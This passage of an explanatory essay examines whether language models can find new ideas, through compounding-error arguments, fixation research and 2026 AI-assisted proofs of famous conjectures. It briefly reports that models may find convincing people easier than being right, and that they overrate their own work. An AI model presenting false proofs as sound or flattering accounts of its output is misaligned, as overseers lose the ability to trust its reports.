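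His view has partly changed. According to The Decoder, he sees the field turning towards systems that adapt to new problems and develop their own solutions, much as programmers do. *ARC Prize 2025* (January 2026), which he wrote with three colleagues, still described AI reasoning as limited by a model's knowledge. The scores since then are hard to reconcile with a strict reading of that claim, because the games are new and use only basic notions such as objects and counting.

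But ARC-AGI tests whether a solver can work out a rule that is new to it. People can solve all the ARC-AGI-3 games, and someone designed every rule in them, so a model could get a perfect score without discovering anything new to humans. According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test an "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas as well as known ones. The claim that such a gap exists is much narrower than the original claim, but like the original, it is a prediction that could fail. Low scores through several generations of models would support it, while another rise like those in the table would leave very little support for the argument.

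### LeCun's argument from compounding errors

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued in 2023 that any model writing one token at a time will drift away from correct answers. Suppose each token has a chance e of being a mistake that ruins the answer, independently of the others. The chance that an answer of n tokens contains no such mistake is

P = (1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1% per token, the chance of making no errors is 37% over 100 tokens and 0.004% over 1,000. Reasoning models write tens of thousands of tokens, so by this argument they should almost never be right.

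The formula assumes that no later token can repair an earlier mistake. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) develops a formal version, which assumes that making two texts longer never brings them closer together. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) likewise argues that a model cannot roll back an early error by itself, and proposes a way to correct its text segment by segment. Although a model cannot delete a token, it can write that the last step was wrong and redo it, as reasoning models often do.

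A small change to the calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a model that has gone wrong gets back on course with probability r at each token. If p is the chance of being on course, then each token lowers p by ep and raises it by r(1 − p). These balance when p = r/(r + e), so the chance of being on course settles at that value instead of falling to zero. With e at 1%:

| Chance of recovery per token | On course after 100 tokens | On course after 1,000 tokens |
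|---|---|---|
| 0 (LeCun's case) | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 39% | 9% |
| 1% | 57% | 50% |
| 10% | 91% | 91% |

Real recovery rates probably vary a lot within one response, since models seem to correct single steps more readily than finished answers.

The assumption that errors are independent is also doubtful, and the real chance of avoiding every error could be higher or lower than the formula gives. It would be higher if only some tokens carried a real risk. Over half the tokens in Qwen3-8B's contest solutions were almost certain, and if only 200 of 1,000 tokens had a 1% chance of error, the model would avoid every error 13% of the time.

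The problem would be worse if one mistake made the next more likely. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) models this with an error rate that grows by a factor of 1 + c at each step, where c is the strength of the effect. If both the starting rate and c are 1%, the rate reaches 2.7% by step 100. These values are illustrative, since the paper does not fit them to data.

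*Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) offers some evidence for the effect. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so mistakes in the earlier digits of the answer shouldn't matter. Yet models often got the last digit wrong after writing the earlier ones themselves, and did better when given the correct earlier digits. The paper suggests that a model that has written a wrong answer may carry on as if the task called for a wrong answer. It describes LeCun's argument as a not fully satisfying explanation, since the last digit doesn't need a long calculation in which errors could occur.

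Nobody seems to have tested the formula directly on current reasoning models. A good test would keep the difficulty of each step fixed and vary only the number of steps. An exponential fall in accuracy would support LeCun's argument, while accuracy that levelled off would show that models correct enough of their mistakes for the formula not to hold.

Even if the formula held exactly, it would limit the length of an answer without limiting its novelty. A thousand tokens containing a new idea would fail as often as a thousand tokens of routine algebra, and the idea might take only one sentence. If each attempt had a 0.004% chance of being free of errors, about one in 23,000 would succeed, and a proof checker could identify it. Search programs that save partial progress would need far fewer attempts.

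### Does getting stuck rule out new ideas?

Another argument is that finding a new approach requires searching elsewhere, and a looping model cannot decide to do that because it does not detect that it is stuck. No well-known researcher seems to have defended this argument in print, but many people probably reach this conclusion when they see a model repeat the same sentence many times.

Noticing a loop is neither enough nor necessary for a model to escape it. One of the Gemma models that Lazaridis and colleagues tested wrote that it was looping and then started the same search again. A random draw or a restart can also send a model down another path without the model recognizing that it is stuck. FunSearch, for example, gave a model new functions whether or not the model had stalled.

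People also get stuck without noticing. In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins asked people to measure amounts of water using three jars. To get 100 units from jars holding 21, 127 and 3, they had to fill the largest, pour off 21, and then pour off 3 twice. After several problems solved the same way, he asked for 20 units from jars holding 23, 49 and 3. The practised method works, but so does filling the 23-unit jar and pouring off 3. Most people who had practised used the long method, while people who had not usually saw the short one. Many who had practised also failed a later problem that only the short method could solve. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect.

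*Trapped by Expectations* (2025) describes a related effect in Karl Duncker's candle problem. People struggled to see that a box of tacks could serve as a candle holder because they thought of it as a container.

Experts have this problem too. In *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (2008), Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet gave expert chess players positions with a familiar winning sequence and a shorter, less familiar one. Players who had found the familiar sequence said they were looking for something better, but their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the first idea. Similarly, a model may write "let me try another way" and then repeat its earlier steps.

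*Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) and *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) both describe experts as especially prone to fixation. In other chess experiments by Bilalić and his colleagues, however, the strongest players were less prone to it than weaker experts. Experts may miss a better idea because their knowledge suggests another one first, but those with even deeper knowledge may find the better idea too.

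Attempts to find the same effect in language models have had mixed results. *Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings* (2023) tested models on puzzles from the British quiz show *Only Connect*, in which players sort 16 clues into four groups and some clues seem to belong to the wrong group. It concludes that the misleading clues fixated the models, much as wrong hints fixate people, but those models are now several generations old.

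*Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (2025) gave worked examples to GPT-4o and two Llama models before a set of mathematics problems. The examples improved the models' results but did not change how many steps they took. The paper cites the models' need for several steps where people need one as a sign of a mental set. This is weak evidence because in Luchins's effect, practice makes people worse at the next problem, and here it made the models better. A closer copy of his experiment would show a model several problems solved the long way, then give it one that only the short way solves, and compare its success with that of a model that had seen no examples.

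The human results refute the general argument that a mind that gets stuck in loops cannot find new ideas. People miss the solution 23 − 3, but people also invented non-Euclidean geometry, so a mind can get stuck without noticing and still have new ideas at other times. The results do not show that language models have such ideas. People who are stuck can sleep on a problem or hear a colleague's suggestion, while a model usually depends on its harness for anything comparable.

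A developer can completely erase a model's failed attempt and let it start again, which isn't possible with a person. If these fresh runs sometimes find an alternative that a stuck run misses, fixation wastes effort but doesn't prevent the model from finding the solution. The looping would be a symptom of something the model lacks if thousands of fresh runs also missed an alternative that people found.

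## Have language models found new approaches to open problems?

In 2026, language models helped solve several problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades without success. A correct solution to such a problem is new to human knowledge even if its method is old. Most of these results come from frontier models that their developers had not released. The results are individual successes, so they show what such models can do but not how often they do it.

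### The unit distance problem

Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives many such pairs if one picks a distance that occurs in many directions and rescales the grid to make that distance 1. Among points with whole-number coordinates, a squared distance of 5 occurs in eight directions, because 5 = 1² + 2², each step can be positive or negative, and the two steps can swap places. Each new prime factor that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 doubles the number of directions:

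| Squared distance | Prime factors | Directions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 8 |
| 65 | 5, 13 | 16 |
| 1,105 | 5, 13, 17 | 32 |
| 32,045 | 5, 13, 17, 29 | 64 |
| 1,185,665 | 5, 13, 17, 29, 37 | 128 |

A grid wide enough to use a given distance needs roughly as many points as the square of that distance. Each doubling therefore multiplies the number of points needed by a larger factor than the last: 13, then 17, 29 and 37. With n points, Erdős's grid has about n^(1 + c/log log n) unit distances for some constant c, and the c/log log n term shrinks towards zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do fundamentally better.

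An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, present a simplified proof, along with comments from each of its nine authors. The argument depends on how primes factor. If one writes the grid points as complex numbers a + bi, then 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i). Dividing one factor by the other gives (3 + 4i)/5, which is exactly 1 away from zero because 3² + 4² = 5². Erdős in effect got more directions by using more primes. The new construction can keep the primes fixed and enlarge the number system instead:

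1. Choose a number system in which each number corresponds to f points, one in each of f copies of the plane. The system's counterparts of whole numbers form a regular lattice in 2f dimensions.
2. In a suitable system, a single prime such as 101 has f pairs of factors instead of one. The number of ways to choose factors from these pairs grows exponentially with f. A counting argument turns the choices into many special numbers that are exactly 1 away from zero in all f copies.
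3. Make the lattice fine enough to contain these special numbers, and take the lattice points within a fixed radius in every copy.
4. Keep only one copy of the plane. This leaves a finite set of points, and adding a special number moves a point by exactly 1.

The resulting set has at most Aᶠ points, and each point has on average at least Bᶠ others at distance 1, where A and B do not depend on f and B is greater than 1. If ε = log B / log A, then Bᶠ = (Aᶠ)^ε, so a set of n points has at least about n^(1+ε) unit distances. Since ε stays the same as f grows, the conjecture is false.

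The argument would fail if the lattice became too sparse as f increased. Algebraic number theorists already knew how to prevent this with a method from Golod and Shafarevich. Any fixed ε above zero refutes Erdős's conjecture, but in the simplified proof ε is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. According to OpenAI (2026), Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians, found a refinement that raises it to 0.014. Even then, n^0.014 does not reach 10 until n is about 10⁷¹.

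### How the model got there

OpenAI was testing a general-purpose reasoning model on a collection of Erdős problems. It had not trained the model specifically for mathematics or given it a program to search through proof strategies. Alon and colleagues report that the model produced the mathematics in one shot, and that people then improved the presentation with help from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The model's argument used several primes and was harder than necessary. After reading it, Sawin noticed that one prime was enough.

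Arul Shankar, another of the nine, read the chain of thought and found that the model spent most of it looking for a counterexample, although most experts believed the conjecture. It moved quickly through ideas from many areas of mathematics. In weaker models, such frequent changes of approach often go with wrong answers, but this model settled on the crucial idea when it reached it and worked through it methodically. OpenAI published only an abridged version of the reasoning, so outsiders cannot use it to count how often the model repeated itself.

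Mathematicians had reasons to avoid this route. Sawin explains that the natural generalisation of the grid uses one fixed number system and gives the same bound whichever system one picks, so there was no obvious reason to try a sequence of larger ones. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample and thought of letting the number systems grow, but such constructions are hard to control and often fail. Thomas Bloom adds that a person would have needed to know the relevant number theory and spend serious time trying to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed.

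Melanie Matchett Wood believes that if someone had asked the same group of experts to look for a counterexample, they could have found one in about the time they spent studying the model's, but nobody had a reason to ask. In her view, the model's advantage was that it had the right knowledge and tried an unpopular direction.

The experts describe the novelty of the method differently. Shankar credits current models with "original ingenious ideas", but Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, says in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". The two judgements are compatible, because other mathematicians had already used the same towers of number systems for codes and sphere packings, and had counted numbers of length 1 in a fixed system, but Alon and colleagues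 identify letting the system grow during that count as a novel ingredient.

### Measuring a discovery in hints

Timothy Gowers, also one of the nine, suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the hints an expert would need to find it. If the hints take k bits and the expert then needs time t to finish, the difficulty is roughly 2ᵏ + t, because someone without the hints could try all 2ᵏ possibilities. For the unit distance problem, he suggests hints such as "look for a counterexample" and, with Sawin's help, "try number fields of increasing degree". He guesses that the full list would be fairly short, and much shorter than the list for Guth and Katz's proof about a related Erdős problem, which needed several surprising ideas.

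Gowers also notes that a hint carries more information if it is surprising. Telling an expert to look for a counterexample provides log₂(1/0.05), or about 4.3 bits, if the expert thinks there is a 5% chance that the conjecture is false. The same hint provides less than one bit to a model that already spends most of its effort on counterexamples. This may partly explain why the model succeeded where people had not.

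The same measure gives a rough idea of which solutions repeated sampling can find. A solution ten bits away from a model's usual output should appear about once in 1,000 attempts, and one 30 bits away about once in a billion. In May, Gowers wrote that models might have an advantage on problems with short lists of hints, but he expected them to soon solve other problems where that advantage would not explain their success as easily.

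### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map turns a list of numbers into another list of the same length, using only addition and multiplication. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks volume near each point. If this determinant is a non-zero constant, any two different inputs that are close enough together have different outputs. The Jacobian conjecture is that any two different inputs then have different outputs, however far apart they are.

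A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions appeared in July 2026. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (Tao, 2026) gives the formula for the map, whose Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere. The map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check this in a few minutes, but Tao thinks brute force was highly unlikely to find the map. The determinant of a map made of three degree-seven polynomials in three variables generally has 1,329 non-constant coefficients, all of which must be zero. Each polynomial has 120 coefficients, so there are only 360 to adjust.

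There is a simpler idea behind the formula. The cubic polynomial x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 has the roots 1, 2 and 3, and one can split it into a linear and a quadratic factor in three ways:

- (x − 1)(x² − 5x + 6)
- (x − 2)(x² − 4x + 3)
- (x − 3)(x² − 3x + 2)

A map that multiplies the two factors therefore sends three different pairs to the same cubic. A small change in the cubic moves its roots only slightly, so starting from any one pair, we can still tell which root belongs to the linear factor, as long as the quadratic factor does not share it. After suitable scaling, the map gives different outputs for nearby inputs, but inputs farther apart can have the same output.

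The hard part is choosing a collection of such pairs that polynomial formulas can match exactly with ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao shows that a certain choice works, but calls this a miracle because he has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation. The construction combines elementary objects in an unexpected way.

Mathematicians worked out this geometric explanation after the result, so it does not show how the model reached the formula. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the map with the proof assistant Isabelle. They report that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the map, and that he credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the model Claude Fable with work that led to the answer. These credits do not show how much of the idea came from the people and how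 much from the model. The conjecture is still open in two dimensions.

### The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture

Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis wanted to know whether quantum computers can have an exponential advantage on yes-or-no questions about random data. They reduced this to a conjecture about polynomials whose inputs are all 0 or 1 and whose values stay between 0 and 1. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives the example

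f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

Flipping x₄ always changes the value by 0.5, while flipping x₃ changes it by only 0.1, so x₄ has more influence. Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that if such a polynomial has a low degree and varies noticeably, at least one input must have substantial influence, no matter how many inputs there are. If they are right, an ordinary computer could read the most influential input, then the next, continuing until the remaining inputs hardly matter. It could then predict the quantum computer's answer on most data without reading exponentially more of the data than the quantum computer does.

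The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) used a research system built on an unreleased Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. The system had a complete proof by the third day. It improved the result twice while working on related problems, and the proof checker Lean accepted the final version. Aaronson, who describes the proof in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), doesn't know how much PSI's system contributed beyond the model itself. He thinks people would very likely have found a proof given some more years.

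According to PSI, the proof builds on ideas by Shachar Lovett and Jiapeng Zhang, by David Reimer and by others. Four researchers who had proved a special case in August told PSI that the proof "draws on and extends several lines of work" and brings them together in "a rather magical way". Their description implies that the proof took more than finding and applying an existing theorem, though they did not single out one idea as wholly new.

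### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that the number of primes up to any point stays very close to a certain estimate. His hypothesis is equivalent to all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some trivial ones, lying on a single line. Alpöge announced on 20 November 2026 that he and Claude had found a proof. By his account, as described in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he steered the work, which began with a simpler kind of mathematical object and then moved to another that offered a chance of combining two ideas. Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof was therefore a collaboration, whereas the model that disproved the unit distance conjecture found the argument by itself.

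Earlier attempts had made partial progress. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that an unreleased version of Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but, in the attempt, had raised the proven lower bound on the share of zeros on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. In October, an AI system proved a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) notes that human experts had worked through that proof, unlike other recent ones.

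Experts had much less to work with when the full proof appeared. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean code, which two organisations responsible for Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the next day. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called the result an "unreadable travesty of slop". Lean can confirm that each step follows, but it cannot identify which steps contain a new idea. If the argument needs anything like this length, no person would have written it out by hand, but it may also contain a much shorter proof.

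### An unfamiliar code

The clearest case of an idea that an expert called new comes from another field. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, no efficient algorithm can give even a slightly better approximation than the standard method, unless P equals NP. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes messages from his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years.

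Proofs in this area use codes, which write information redundantly enough that checking a few places can reveal errors. Moshkovitz would have expected this proof to use the long code or the short code, but she wrote that it "invents a completely new bizarre code", built by a strange recursive construction. She thought a proof using a more natural code might exist.

This was Moshkovitz's first reaction, on the night of the release, to a paper she found almost impossible to read without AI help. Closer reading could reveal a precedent. But she knew the existing methods well, and a language model that only retrieved known constructions would be unlikely to produce one that a specialist did not recognise.

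### Which parts were new?

| Result | What seems new in the method | Contribution of people |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance | Known number theory in a new setting, along a route that experts had avoided | Checked and simplified the finished proof |
| Jacobian | An unexpected combination of elementary objects | Prompted the question; explained the map afterwards |
| Aaronson–Ambainis | Several lines of work extended and combined | Built the research system and ran it |
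| Riemann | Unclear when the proof appeared, because of its length | Guided the search |
| Unique Games | A code that a specialist did not recognise | Unclear |

In the cases that experts understand best, the model mainly combined known ideas. Boden calls this combinational creativity, and it was enough to settle problems that had been open for decades. The unit distance proof also contains a step that nobody had taken before in that kind of count, so the model did not simply look up a finished method.

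The table probably understates how new the methods are, because people understand a proof sooner when it is short and uses familiar tools. Victor Wang notes in the remarks by Alon and colleagues that the unit distance proof was fairly easy to check because a complete argument fits into a few pages. Proofs with unfamiliar ideas take longer, so experts may not yet have judged the most original results.

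Hindsight can have the same effect. Tsimerman warns that it is tempting to call a finished proof obvious. To find this proof himself, he would have had to choose the size of the primes, the size of the region and how the number systems grow, without knowing whether any choice would work.

### Problems that resisted

Some famous problems were still open in early December 2026, including P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Its algebraic counterpart was solved on 23 November, when Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs that VP and VNP are different, as Aaronson (2026) describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

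That result compares two formulas for the numbers in a square matrix. For the matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger matrices, a short sequence of additions and multiplications computes the determinant, and the new theorem shows that no such short sequence computes the permanent. Anthropic's proof gives a somewhat stronger lower bound on the number of operations than OpenAI's, so the two arguments differ at least in detail, although models from different companies often produce similar answers. Researchers have regarded this problem as a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s, but the methods that solved it may not work on P versus NP.

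Past failures also don't show that a problem is out of reach. After Claude's failed attempt in August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the Riemann hypothesis was no closer to being solved than a week earlier. The proof came about three months later. OpenAI announced a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson writes that he had never expected proving a lower bound above 2 for this exponent to be much easier than resolving P versus NP.

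The unit distance method has limits too. Sawin tried to extend it to two related questions, the smallest number of different distances among n points and the number of unit distances in three dimensions, and found serious obstacles in both. So one of the year's most successful new ideas may apply to few other problems, as is common with people's ideas.

### The failures nobody announces

The published successes don't show how often models succeed. If one company solves 10 of 1,000 open problems and another solves 10 of 20, both can announce ten solutions. Daniel Litt observes in his comments on the unit distance proof that the best autonomous results in mathematics have come from running models on whole lists of problems and solving some of them. OpenAI found that proof this way but did not report how many other problems the model had attempted or how many it had solved.

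Sometimes the only sign of a failed attempt is a missing result. Aaronson was surprised that the 372 results OpenAI released in October did not include his conjecture with Ambainis. He assumes OpenAI had tried it. If so, the attempt failed a few weeks before PSI announced a proof, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it lasted an hour or a month.

Wood also points out that the public record of the unit distance result does not include all the times that a model has claimed a proof and been wrong. She expects that in many cases it will be easier for a model to convince people than to be correct. A proof assistant can catch such errors if people have stated the theorem correctly. Without one, experts must spend time on each false proof, and announcements do not report that time either.

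A few published counts include failures:

| Attempts | Outcome |
|---|---|
| AlphaProof Nexus on 353 open Erdős problems | 9 solved |
| AlphaEvolve on 67 problems | 23 improved, 36 matched, 8 below the best known result |
| One project's 200+ research cycles on the Riemann hypothesis | No progress |

The AlphaEvolve figures come from Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), which describes the improvements as small. The last row comes from *200 AI attempts at the Riemann Hypothesis. Zero proofs. Surprisingly interesting* (2026), a public log of six months of work by an AI agent. Its author forbade the agent to claim progress, to keep it from presenting a false proof. Claude later helped prove the same hypothesis, so the 200 failures are evidence about that agent and its search method, not about language models in general.

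The problems in the table differ too much in difficulty to give an overall success rate. But the table does show that a system can produce impressive results with a low success rate. At AlphaProof Nexus's rate, a company that ran its system on 1,000 similar problems could expect to solve about 25, and it could report those without mentioning the 975 failures.

One correct proof is enough to show that models can find new solutions, even after a million failed runs, so selective reporting does not weaken that evidence. But when reporting is selective, nobody can use the announcements to estimate how likely a model is to solve the next problem, or to tell whether its failed runs mostly repeat the same few ideas. A company could make the estimate possible by publishing its list of problems before a run and the outcome for every problem afterwards. To let others check for repeated ideas, it would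 also have to release the failed attempts.

### The same generation of models at ordinary research

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tested recent models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Epoch judged the models' work by the standards it expects of human work, and reported the results whether or not they were impressive. In October, the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average.

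In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models in November, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities. None of the six met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

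This seems to conflict with the proofs of famous conjectures, partly because Epoch counts every result, while announcements in mathematics report the best ones. The tasks also differ in how inadequate work can be detected. In mathematics, a model can discard a proof because a step does not follow, and the proof checker Lean can reject an argument that the model judged correct. No comparable program can detect that a research plan is dull or that an analysis has missed the main finding in a set of data, so when a model overrates its first attempt at such a task, little prompts it to try again.

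Reusing existing ideas can also produce valuable results in mathematics. The unit distance proof reused much existing number theory, and its value came from applying that theory where nobody else had. A research plan that applies standard ideas to a standard question lacks this benefit.

Epoch's test does not show whether a model lacks good ideas or fails to recognise them. To find out, researchers could have a model write 50 plans for the same project and ask experts to pick the best without knowing who or what wrote them. If the best plan regularly met Epoch's standard, the model would mainly need to get better at judging its own work. If all 50 were variations on the same inadequate plan, the model would instead need some way to produce different ideas.
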